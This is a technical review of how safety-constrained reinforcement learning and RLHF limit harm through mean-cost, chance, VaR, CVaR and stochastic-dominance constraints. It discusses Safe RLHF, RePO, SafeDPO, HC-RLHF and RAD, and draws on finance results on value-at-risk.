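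Trained policies can keep their average cost within the budget and still have episodes that far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with five standard algorithms and ran each policy for 100 episodes. In a task where a robot steers towards goals among hazards, Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, with both figures averaged over three training runs. The other four algorithms exceeded the budget on average in every task, so their costly episodes were partly due to their failure to satisfy the constraint.

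*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a smaller example. An agent can repeatedly choose "left", which adds 1 to both its reward and its damage, or choose "right", after which no more damage occurs. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only mean damage is limited to 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 every time. Both policies earn an average reward of 5. But the random policy does no damage in one episode out of six, and does damage of 20 or more in about 2.6% of episodes, compared with the 25% that Markov's inequality allows.

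This protection disappears if costs can be negative, because negative costs in harmless cases can offset the costs of harmful ones. Suppose a cost above zero means harm, and a system has a cost of 0.1 in 99 of 100 cases and −10 in the other. Its mean cost is −0.001, so it meets a mean limit of zero even though it does harm in 99% of cases.

### How Safe RLHF came to use an average

Language-model training commonly uses costs that can be negative. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to score well on a reward model built from people's comparisons between pairs of responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each response, marking it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model R on the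 helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C's output should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down the constraint they wanted:

maximise E[R(y, x)], subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model may give.

They considered it difficult to guarantee this for all possible responses with reinforcement learning, so they trained under a different constraint:

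maximise E[R(y, x)], subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0.

Here d is an offset that lowers the permitted mean from 0 to −d, unlike the budget d used elsewhere. Dai and colleagues introduced it to control the probability of harmful responses, but it does so only loosely. Suppose the cost C is never below −20 and the offset is 5. Then C + 20 is never negative and its mean is at most 15, so by Markov's inequality almost 75% of responses could still be harmful.

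Many later methods also limit average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason as Dai and colleagues, that a problem with a limit on every possible response is hard to solve with neural networks. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) limits the average even though it doesn't change the language model's weights. It uses a small calibration set to choose λ for the average-cost limit, then generates several responses to each prompt and picks the one with the best combination of reward and cost.

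### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named the problem with limiting average harm "safety compensation". In their example, the responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

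This exchange looks even stranger when costs are converted to probabilities. In Safe RLHF, a cost of C corresponds to an estimated probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) that a response is more harmful than one on the border between safe and unsafe. That probability is 99.3% at a cost of 5, 0.7% at −5, and 0.005% at −10. Going from −5 to −10 therefore lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, but doubles the harm elsewhere that the response can offset. The average of the two probabilities in the example is about 50%.

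Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in training. They used Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with the public prompts and cost model from the Safe RLHF project. They selected prompts on which the model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model. They then trained the model with Safe RLHF and with their own method, five times each with different random seeds. At the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under their method. Safe RLHF raises its multiplier only when the average cost exceeds the limit, and here the average had been under the limit from the start.

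### Penalising only the positive part

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, max(C, 0). The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5, so the harmless response no longer offsets the harmful one. Because the positive part is never negative, its mean can be zero only if no response has a positive cost. Requiring a mean of zero is therefore equivalent to the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues originally wanted. If training only gets the mean down to 0.1, then by Markov's inequality at most 2% of responses can have a cost of 5 or more.

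In each training batch, RePO separates the responses by the sign of their cost. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times cost. The penalty weight λ never decreases, because the constraint sets a limit of zero on the average of the costs' positive parts, and that average cannot be negative. Peng and colleagues point out that this also undermines the usual theory of Lagrange multipliers, which assumes that some policy falls strictly below the limit. Their equivalence theorem instead lets λ grow without bound. In practice they capped λ, at 15 for Alpaca-7B, so training applies a large but finite penalty and some unsafe responses remain.

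In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues started from models whose average cost was above the limit. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. They tested Alpaca-7B and a smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B, which they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, as a second evaluator.

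| Starting model | Safety training | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
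| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's mean cost was almost 7 points below the limit, but the same cost model rated 23% of the Llama model's responses unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar mean costs, but 9.4% of responses were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. For both models, helpfulness rose slightly with RePO and fell with Safe RLHF.

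The comparison has some weaknesses. The Safe RLHF and SACPO versions of Alpaca-7B were public models trained by other groups, so they may differ from the RePO version in more than the form of the penalty. The cost model that graded the responses had also supplied the training signal. GPT-4o was a more independent judge and still ranked RePO first for both starting models. Safety rates were lower under GPT-4o, partly because it graded responses to different prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful answers.

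RePO also relies heavily on the cost model's zero point. If a harmful response has a cost of −1, RePO treats it as safe and trains the language model only to make it more helpful, whereas Safe RLHF also trains the language model to lower the cost as long as λ is positive. The average costs in the table suggest that RePO's responses did not cluster just below zero, but a better penalty still cannot correct a cost that has the wrong sign. Even good cost models make some of these errors. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that its own cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

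Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the per-response constraint without using a cost model. They prove that the best policy under this constraint starts from a reference model, gives every unsafe response a probability of zero, and shifts the remaining probability towards more helpful responses. The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses at least some fixed minimum probability.

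To train towards this policy, Kim and colleagues edit the human comparisons. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two, and if both are unsafe, it discards the pair. A network trained on about 27,000 such examples only approximates the ideal policy and can still give unsafe responses. But developers no longer have to use an average for lack of a practical way to train with the original constraint. For language models, they could also use CVaR limits or dominance limits, the latter of which compare whole distributions of cost.

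### Compensation within a run

Low-cost steps can also offset high-cost ones within a run. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected total cost and still take isolated unsafe actions, and proposes checking each action against a threshold based on the remaining budget. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses the positive part, as RePO does, but applies it to each step. It adds up only the amounts by which a step's mean cost exceeds its limit, so a step below its limit cannot offset one above it.

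Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost does not distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. Their main concern is how long a violation lasts. In one example, two simulated agents try to get close to the centre of a forbidden zone and incur a cost of 1 for each step inside it. Their total costs are similar, but one agent stays inside for 8 steps in a row, while the other never stays for more than 3.

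Eckel and colleagues propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps. They divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each trajectory by the trajectory's length, take the highest value in each batch, and average these values over a period of training. In their results, they average only the highest 10% of the batch values. A result of 0.5 means that, in those batches, the worst trajectory spent on average half its length in a single violation.

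In the hardest version of the forbidden-zone task, two algorithms had the same cost per step over all of training, 0.11. In the last third of training, their consecutive-cost values were 0.20 and 0.50, and the algorithm with the higher value, meaning longer violations, was the one that limits CVaR instead of the mean. This can happen because adding up the costs discards their order. Eight unsafe steps give a total of 8 whether they are consecutive or scattered, so any risk measure applied to the total has the same value in both cases. Designers who care about how long violations last have to include duration in the cost function.

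Whether the length of violations matters depends on the kind of harm. In another simulated task, one algorithm had roughly twice the cost per step of another (0.33 against 0.17) but much shorter violations late in training (0.21 against 0.58), and Eckel and colleagues judge it the safer one. That is reasonable if harm builds up the longer a violation lasts, as when a motor overheats. But if every unsafe step is a separate collision, the algorithm with the lower cost per step is safer because it has about half as many collisions.

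The measure can also mislead when used alone. One algorithm scored low on it by taking the shortest route through the forbidden zone, although its cost was about 9 per run, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore interpret the measure alongside expected cost. They use it to evaluate training and leave its use as a training objective to future work. Their results come from simulations with three random seeds per algorithm.

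### High confidence in the average

A training run can appear to meet a mean limit because the sample of responses happened to be a lucky one. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside part of the prompts for a final test and trains on the rest under a deliberately strict constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost. It then measures the costs of the trained model's responses to the unused prompts and calculates

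upper bound = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation) / √m,

where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the upper bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, a value the user chooses. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment as in testing.

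In 30 trials with a small language model and δ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would have been only 4%. Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest limits and HC-RLHF met all five, though with only one trial at each limit.

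All of this concerns the probability that E[C] is too high, which is different from the probability that a response is harmful. Suppose a model gives 4,000 test responses with a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. With δ at 10%, the upper bound on E[C] is about −0.3, so the model meets a limit of zero. If its costs follow a bell curve, 48% of its responses have a cost above zero. Testing four million responses would shrink the margin for sampling error from 0.2 to less than 0.01, but 48% of responses would still have a cost above zero.

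It is also less certain what a cost of zero means here than in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses and left out the part of the training that used the harmful and harmless labels. Comparisons depend only on differences in cost, so adding 10 to every cost would fit them equally well, and this training therefore does not place zero at the border between harmless and harmful responses.

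The same distinction matters outside language models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm tries during learning meets an expected-cost limit. It also states that this does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

The held-out test does not depend on the choice of cost. A developer could score every harmful response as 1 and every harmless one as 0, so the mean would be the share of harmful responses. If 40 of 4,000 test responses were harmful, the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 1.2%. If the labels are right, this bound would be far more useful to most people than one on the average output of a cost model.

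### When averages are appropriate

Limits on average harm work well when harms are small, numerous and interchangeable. Suppose a delivery robot's scuffs and scratches cost an average of £4 per trip to repair, with a standard deviation of £10, and the trips are independent. Over 10,000 trips, the total will be about £40,000, with a standard deviation of only £1,000. Expensive trips and cheap ones offset each other in the company's accounts, so a limit on the mean matches the company's intended limit almost exactly.

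A predictable total is not enough by itself. The robot that crosses roads without waiting causes a harm of 100 on 2% of trips. Over 10,000 independent trips, its total harm will be about 20,000, with a standard deviation of 1,400, so the total is also quite predictable. But it consists of about 200 collisions, and the people in them gain nothing from the trips without collisions. Similarly, a chatbot's extremely cautious answer to one user does not help another user who received dangerous medical advice.

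An average over many years is also a poor guide to the harm on a single day if the vehicles' failures are not independent. For example, a faulty map update could send the whole fleet onto the wrong side of the road on the same day, causing many harms at once.

Defenders of the mean can argue that the collision example uses the wrong cost function. If a collision is much worse than 100 scrapes, its cost should be much higher than 100. At a cost of 10,000 per collision, the robot's mean rises from 2 to 200, which exceeds the limit of 4. This works well when designers can assign a severity to each event, because the costs still add up step by step and training remains easy. It is less convenient when the harm depends on the whole run, because the extra cost of another unsafe step then depends on how many came before it. Very large costs on very rare events also make the mean hard to estimate.

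A suitable cost function can turn a limit on mean cost into a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a run of T + 1 steps in which this probability should be at most δ. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, so the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the mean total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. The probability of any unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. The guarantee holds exactly without discounting and approximately with it.

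These costs can be negative, but the limit still protects individual runs because a completely safe run can offset only δ of an unsafe step. With δ at 0.05, it takes at least 19 safe runs to offset one run with a single unsafe step. In Safe RLHF, by contrast, a harmless response can offset as much harm as the cost model's scale allows.

Limiting the harm of every response can make a system too cautious. Dai and colleagues observe that refusing to answer can make a model safe but also makes it useless. A limit with no exceptions encourages refusal wherever the cost model's estimates are uncertain. A developer might reasonably accept a few mildly rude answers in exchange for a more helpful chatbot, and set a limit on their average number. A low average is much less reassuring for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, because one response may be enough.

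## Limits on the probability and the tail of harm

A chance constraint, P(C > b) ≤ δ, limits how often harm C exceeds a threshold b, but not by how much. If a delivery robot may cause harm above 10 on at most 1% of trips, a policy that causes harm of 11 on those trips and a policy that causes harm of 11,000 both satisfy the constraint. The equivalent VaR limit doesn't restrict the size of the excess either.

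This becomes more dangerous when an optimiser chooses which cases exceed the threshold. Preventing harm usually reduces reward, and a mild case above the threshold uses up as much of the allowance as a terrible one. The policy with the highest reward therefore prevents harm where doing so reduces reward only a little, and uses the allowance where prevention would reduce it a lot, which is often where the harm is worst.

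For example, rain might make the pavement slippery on 20% of a robot's trips, and dense fog might hide pedestrians on 1%. Keeping harm below 10 takes 3 extra minutes per trip in rain and 40 in fog. If the reward is speed, the best policy slows down in rain and drives through fog at full speed. Slowing down a little in fog might halve the harm, but if the harm stayed above 10, the robot would lose time without coming closer to meeting the constraint.

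### An investor with a VaR limit

Finance has an exact version of this argument. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro worked out how an investor who maximises expected utility behaves under a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The investor trades until a fixed date and cares about final wealth W, with each extra unit worth less than the one before. The limit requires W to be at or above a floor with probability at least 1 − α.

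The market in the model is complete, which means that the investor can buy protection against each state of the world separately. Choosing a trading strategy is then the same as choosing how much wealth to have in each state, within a budget. Let ξ be the price of one unit of wealth in a state, divided by the probability of that state. It is highest in the worst states, when share prices have collapsed and money is scarce. The investor's problem is to

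maximise E[u(W)], subject to E[ξW] ≤ initial wealth and P(W ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − α.

With logarithmic utility, an investor with no VaR limit chooses W = 1/(yξ), where the number y makes the plan cost exactly the initial wealth. Wealth then falls smoothly as states get worse. Under a binding VaR limit, the best plan divides the states into three regions:

- In good states, where ξ is low, 1/(yξ) is above the floor and the investor needs no protection.
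- In intermediate states, 1/(yξ) would be below the floor, so the investor buys enough protection to end exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of α, the investor buys no protection and wealth drops back to 1/(yξ).

Cost explains the pattern. Lifting wealth to the floor in a given state costs ξ times the gap, and both ξ and the gap grow as states get worse. But each state counts towards the limit only through its probability, so the investor saves the most by leaving wealth below the floor in the worst states. These states depend only on α and the distribution of ξ, not on the investor's wealth or preferences. All investors with the same α in the same market therefore remain exposed to losses in the same states.

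In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, the investor starts with 1, the floor is 0.9, α is 1% and the horizon is one year. The intermediate region runs from ξ = 0.99 to ξ = 2.23. Reaching the floor costs about 0.19 per unit of probability at ξ = 1.2 and about 1.11 at ξ = 2.23, almost six times as much. The investor ends with 0.90 if ξ is just below 2.23 and 0.40 if it is just above. An investor with no limit would end with 0.45 at that point. The investor with the limit ends with less because they have to pay for protection in the intermediate states, which raises y from 1 to 1.12 and lowers wealth by about 11% in every good state and every one of the worst states.

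### Limiting expected losses instead

Basak and Shapiro compare the VaR limit with a limit on expected losses,

E[ξ × max(floor − W, 0)] ≤ ε.

This is the cost today of covering every shortfall below the floor, so a large shortfall uses up more of the limit than a small one. The best plan again has three regions, but in the worst states the investor now buys partial protection and ends with more than an investor who has no limit. Their formulas give the following results for the same example with ε = 0.01, where loss means initial wealth minus final wealth.

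| | No limit | VaR limit | Expected-loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in good states, relative to no limit | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| Chance of ending below the floor | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| 99% VaR of the loss | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 99% CVaR of the loss | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The VaR limit lowers VaR from 0.55 to 0.10 but raises CVaR, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, from 0.60 to 0.65. Someone who monitored only VaR would see a large improvement and miss this increase. The expected-loss limit costs about the same in good states and cuts CVaR almost by half, but the investor ends below the floor about three times as often as under the VaR limit, usually by a small amount.

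Basak and Shapiro compared the VaR limit with the expected-loss limit for 81 combinations of horizon, risk aversion and strictness. In the worst states, losses under the VaR limit were between just over 1 and 16 times those under the expected-loss limit. The ratio was close to 1 mainly for cautious investors with short horizons, some of whom met the expected-loss limit without changing their plans. Compared with having no limit, the VaR limit increased losses in the worst states by only 1% to 10%. The larger problem in this model is that the VaR limit fails to prevent these losses while removing nearly all the smaller ones that might have served as a warning.

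The VaR limit also changes how the investor trades before the final date. When wealth is close to the boundary between the intermediate and worst states, the investor holds more stock than an investor with no limit. A rise in the market could still bring wealth back to the floor, and the limit does not restrict how far wealth can fall below it. Under the expected-loss limit, the investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an investor with no limit.

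A policy trained under a chance constraint on accumulated harm can have a similar incentive. If the harm threshold for a trip is 10 and a robot has already caused 11, the constraint gives it no reason to be careful for the rest of that trip.

### How far the result extends

The proof requires an agent that can treat intermediate and worst states differently. An investor whose only choice was how to split money between shares and cash at the start would have to hold fewer shares to reduce the chance of a loss, which would also shrink the largest losses. Similarly, a robot can meet its limit by being careful only in rain if it can tell rain from fog, but not if it has a single speed setting for all weather. Better perception and finer control usually make a system safer, but they also make it easier to concentrate the allowed failures in the worst cases.

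The model also assumes that the investor knows the probabilities, is too small to affect prices and faces the limit only once, at the end. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions.

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), studied a market in which half the investors have a VaR limit and their trades move prices. The limit usually made share returns less volatile and large falls less likely. But when α was 5% instead of 1%, falls of more than 25% became more likely than in a market without limits. Raising the floor from 0.95 to 0.99 had a similar effect on falls of more than 30%. VaR limits therefore did not always harm the market as a whole, but an investor with a limit still ended up poorer in the worst states than one without.

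Berkelaar and colleagues also found that the trading pattern resembles that of loss-averse people, who avoid small losses but take risky bets to win back money once they are behind.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* that sudden price jumps weaken the original result. When investors demand a higher premium for bearing jump risk, the investor with the VaR limit protects against more of the bad states and, halfway to the final date, is richer than an investor without a limit in more of them. But in the unprotected 1% of states, the investor with the limit still ends with less than the one without, with 82% as much in one example with jumps, compared with 89% in the example without jumps.

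Zhang and colleagues also show that an investor who ignores jumps will break the VaR limit. In their example, the unprotected region starts at ξ = 2.23 without jumps but should start at 3.51 with them. An investor who keeps using 2.23 leaves states with a total probability above 1% unprotected. This investor fails to comply because the market model is wrong, and a better estimate would fix that. The larger losses in Basak and Shapiro's model occur even though the investor's estimates are exact.

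How often someone checks the limit may matter more. Zhang and colleagues report that Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) found a regularly re-evaluated VaR limit suitable for managing risk. This is probably because a large bet on shares immediately raises the next period's VaR, so the investor cannot make the desperate bets that a single final check allows. Basak and Shapiro say that their solution keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly, but they did not publish the details. For a robot, the comparable measure would be to recalculate the probability of serious harm during each trip and limit it from that point on.

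### Planning for the worst case within a likely set

Some methods that plan for a worst case are in effect VaR limits. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) analyses a system that does not know the true state of the world but has a prediction set, a list of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The system picks the action whose worst result within the set is best. The actual result is at least as good as that worst result whenever the true state is in the set, and so with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not limit how bad the result can be when the true state is outside the set.

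Simeone proves that a system can find the action with the best VaR in this way if it uses the right prediction set. For any action, the set that gives the strongest guarantee contains only states where the result is at or above the VaR, so it leaves out the states where that action does worst, as the investor's plan does.

Conformal prediction, a method for building prediction sets from data, usually guarantees coverage only on average over all observations. A robot's sets could contain the true state on every clear day but on only half of foggy days. If 10% of days were foggy, average coverage would be 95%, but the robot would plan for the wrong situations on half of the foggy days, when it most needed a good plan.

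Chance constraints still suit some kinds of harm. If crossing the threshold is itself the disaster, as when a dam overflows or a patient dies, it may make little sense to ask how far the harm exceeded it. A chance constraint also requires less of the cost function, which only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. It is easier to test, too. If 300 independent runs produce no case over the threshold, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, the possibility that such cases occur on 1% of runs or more, however severe the unseen cases might be.

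### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR accounts for severity because it averages the harm in the tail instead of counting the outcomes there. In the investor example, the plan chosen under the VaR limit has a 99% CVaR of 0.65, so a CVaR limit of 0.60 would rule it out. In the delivery example, slowing down a little in fog would lower the CVaR and bring the robot closer to meeting its limit, even if the harm stayed above 10.

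A CVaR limit also implies the matching VaR limit, because VaR is never larger than CVaR at the same level. If the 95% CVaR is at most 10, harm exceeds 10 on at most 5% of runs. The converse is false, since a policy with a 95% VaR of 10 can have any CVaR of 10 or more.

Basak and Shapiro's expected-loss limit differs from CVaR, the average loss in the tail, because it uses a fixed floor and weights losses by their price. They considered CVaR but chose their measure to separate the effect of counting losses from the effect of averaging them. Their comparison therefore supports taking severity into account but does not test CVaR itself.

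CVaR also behaves better than VaR when someone adds up the risks of several activities. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions for what they called a coherent risk measure:

- If one policy's cost is at least as high as another's in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
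- The risk of two activities together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR meets all four, but VaR can fail the last. Consider two robots that each have an independent 4% chance per day of a collision with a harm of 100. The 95% VaR of each robot is 0, because a collision happens on fewer than 5% of days. The chance that at least one of them has a collision is 7.84%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100. A company that measured only the 95% VaR of each robot separately would find no risk. The 95% CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, so adding the separate figures gives 160, which overstates the combined risk.

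### Weighting the whole distribution

CVaR belongs to a larger family, the spectral risk measures, which the finance researcher Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002. They have the form

ρ(C) = ∫₀¹ Q(q) φ(q) dq.

Here Q(q) is the VaR at level q, so Q(0.95) is the 95% VaR. The function φ sets the weight of each level. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and never decrease as q rises, so a worse case never counts for less than a milder one. Every measure in this family is coherent.

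Weighting all cases equally gives the mean. CVaR at the 90% level gives no weight to the best 90% of cases and equal weight to the rest. VaR puts all its weight on one level and none on the worse cases beyond it, so it is not a spectral risk measure.

Other choices increase the weight gradually. With φ(q) = 2q, the worst 5% of cases get just under 10% of the weight, compared with 5% under the mean and 50% under the 90% CVaR. Gradual weights avoid a sudden cut-off below which cases are ignored. But someone still has to choose the weights, and a measure called "risk-averse" can still be close to the mean.

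### The Basel Committee's change of measure

Basak and Shapiro note that from January 1998 large banks could use VaR to set the capital they hold against market losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, later replaced VaR because it wanted a measure that captured tail risk better. Under its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), banks that use their own risk models calculate capital from expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) at the 97.5% level instead of VaR at the 99% level.

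The change in level kept the two measures comparable when losses follow a bell curve. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. Expected shortfall is noticeably higher only when the tail is heavier than a bell curve's.

The Committee kept VaR for checking the models against actual results. A supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the VaR and compare that count with the expected number, whereas checking an average of rare losses requires much more data. Designers of AI systems could similarly use one measure to set the limit and another to test the underlying model.

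### Weaknesses of CVaR

The most practical difficulty with using CVaR as a limit is the shortage of data. In 1,000 test runs, only the worst 50 determine the estimate of the 95% CVaR, and only the worst 10 determine that of the 99% CVaR. If one of those 50 runs has a harm of 1,000 instead of 10, the 95% estimate rises by about 20. Training has the same problem, because a policy that learns from the 95% CVaR gets most of its information about safety from one run in twenty.

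CVaR can be infinite when the tail of harm is very heavy. Suppose the probability that harm exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1. The 95% VaR is then 20, but the average of the harms beyond 20 is infinite. Any finite sample still gives a finite estimate, which tends to grow with the sample size, so such a system can appear to meet its limit in a small test. If the probability is instead 1/x^1.1, the CVaR is finite but 11 times the VaR, and an estimate from a realistic sample will usually be much too low. Capping the cost function guarantees a finite CVaR but makes all harms above the cap count the same.

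A CVaR limit also averages harms within the tail. Under a 95% CVaR limit of 40, a policy may cause a harm of 1,000 on one run in 1,000, provided the rest of its worst 5% of runs average no more than about 20. The milder cases in the tail offset the catastrophe, so safety compensation still occurs, though on a smaller scale than under a mean limit.

How much weight CVaR gives a rare catastrophe depends on the chosen level, and usually nothing in the problem determines that level. If harm is 1,000 on one run in 1,000 and zero otherwise, the CVaR is 1,000 at the 99.9% level, 100 at 99% and 20 at 95%, while the mean is 1. A designer who uses 95% because other papers do is deciding how much a catastrophe counts, perhaps without noticing.

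### Comparing whole distributions

First-order stochastic dominance avoids the choice of level by comparing two policies at every level. One policy's cost distribution is lower in this sense if its VaR is no higher than the other's at every level from 0 to 100%. Its mean, its CVaR at any level and any other spectral risk measure are then also no higher, and its cost is no more likely to exceed any given threshold.

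This comparison also depends only on the order of the costs, so errors in their scale don't affect it. A cost function that ranks all outcomes correctly but understates how much worse the worst ones are still gives the right answer about dominance, though its CVaR may be wrong. However, many pairs of policies are not comparable, because each is better at some levels. Dominance is also relative, so a policy that dominates a dangerous reference can still be dangerous.

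Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use the idea to train language models. Chittepu also led the work on HC-RLHF, which tests with high confidence whether mean cost is within a limit. The new method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the costs of the trained model's responses with those of a reference model, the version that existed before safety training. It maximises reward subject to

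∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q give the costs of the reference model and the trained model at each level. The formula adds up the improvements over the reference, and κ is the total improvement required. RAD can also weight the levels with φ, so that improvements in the tail count for more.

The constraint adds up the improvements at levels where the trained model is better and ignores levels where it is worse, so it does not require dominance. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity "does not by itself certify" dominance. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 on 95% of responses and 10 on the other 5%, and the trained model's costs are −12 and 100 on the same groups. The improvements add up to 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which meets a requirement of 10, although the worst 5% of responses now have ten times the cost.

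In this example the mean falls by only 6.9, so a constraint that required the mean to fall by 10 would have rejected the trained model. This is true in general, because

total improvement = fall in the mean + total worsening.

With equal weights, RAD's constraint as written is therefore looser than the mean limit it is supposed to improve on. Any model that lowers the mean by κ meets RAD's constraint, but so do some models that lower the mean by less or even raise it.

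Weighting the tail narrows the problem but does not remove it. If RAD weights only the worst tenth of responses, improvements in most of that tenth can satisfy the constraint while the very worst responses get worse. For example, the reference might have a cost of 20 throughout its worst tenth, while the trained model has a cost of 5 on nine-tenths of its own worst tenth and 500 on the rest. The weighted improvement is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, but the 90% CVaR rises from 20 to 54.5.

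Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted risk falls by at least κ minus the total weighted worsening. The full reduction of κ is therefore guaranteed only if nothing worsens at the levels that carry weight. They say that worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training. Reversing the two terms in the formula would constrain worsening instead, and requiring the total weighted worsening to be zero would be equivalent to dominance. RePO similarly gives no credit for harmlessness, because it penalises only the positive part of each cost.

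The training procedure partly makes up for the loose constraint. RAD gives each response a bonus that never increases with the response's cost, so training generally shifts probability towards lower-cost responses. However, at levels where the trained model is already worse than the reference, a response with a cost of 60 gets the same bonus as one with a cost of 100, apart from the effect of the smoothing that RAD uses to calculate its gradients.

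### How RAD performed

Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. They required a total improvement of 10 from RAD and limited Safe RLHF's mean cost to −10. Since the reference model's mean cost was about zero, the two requirements were similar in size. They trained each version three times and used the cost model to classify responses to held-out prompts as safe or unsafe. They also asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

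| RAD weighting | Safe responses (cost model) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The last four weightings gradually give more weight to worse cases, each in a different way. The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Safe RLHF had 93% safe responses, compared with 55% for the reference model. RAD with equal weights was no better than Safe RLHF, as the comparison of the two constraints would suggest. The VaR version had the lowest average share of safe responses, and that share varied widely between training runs.

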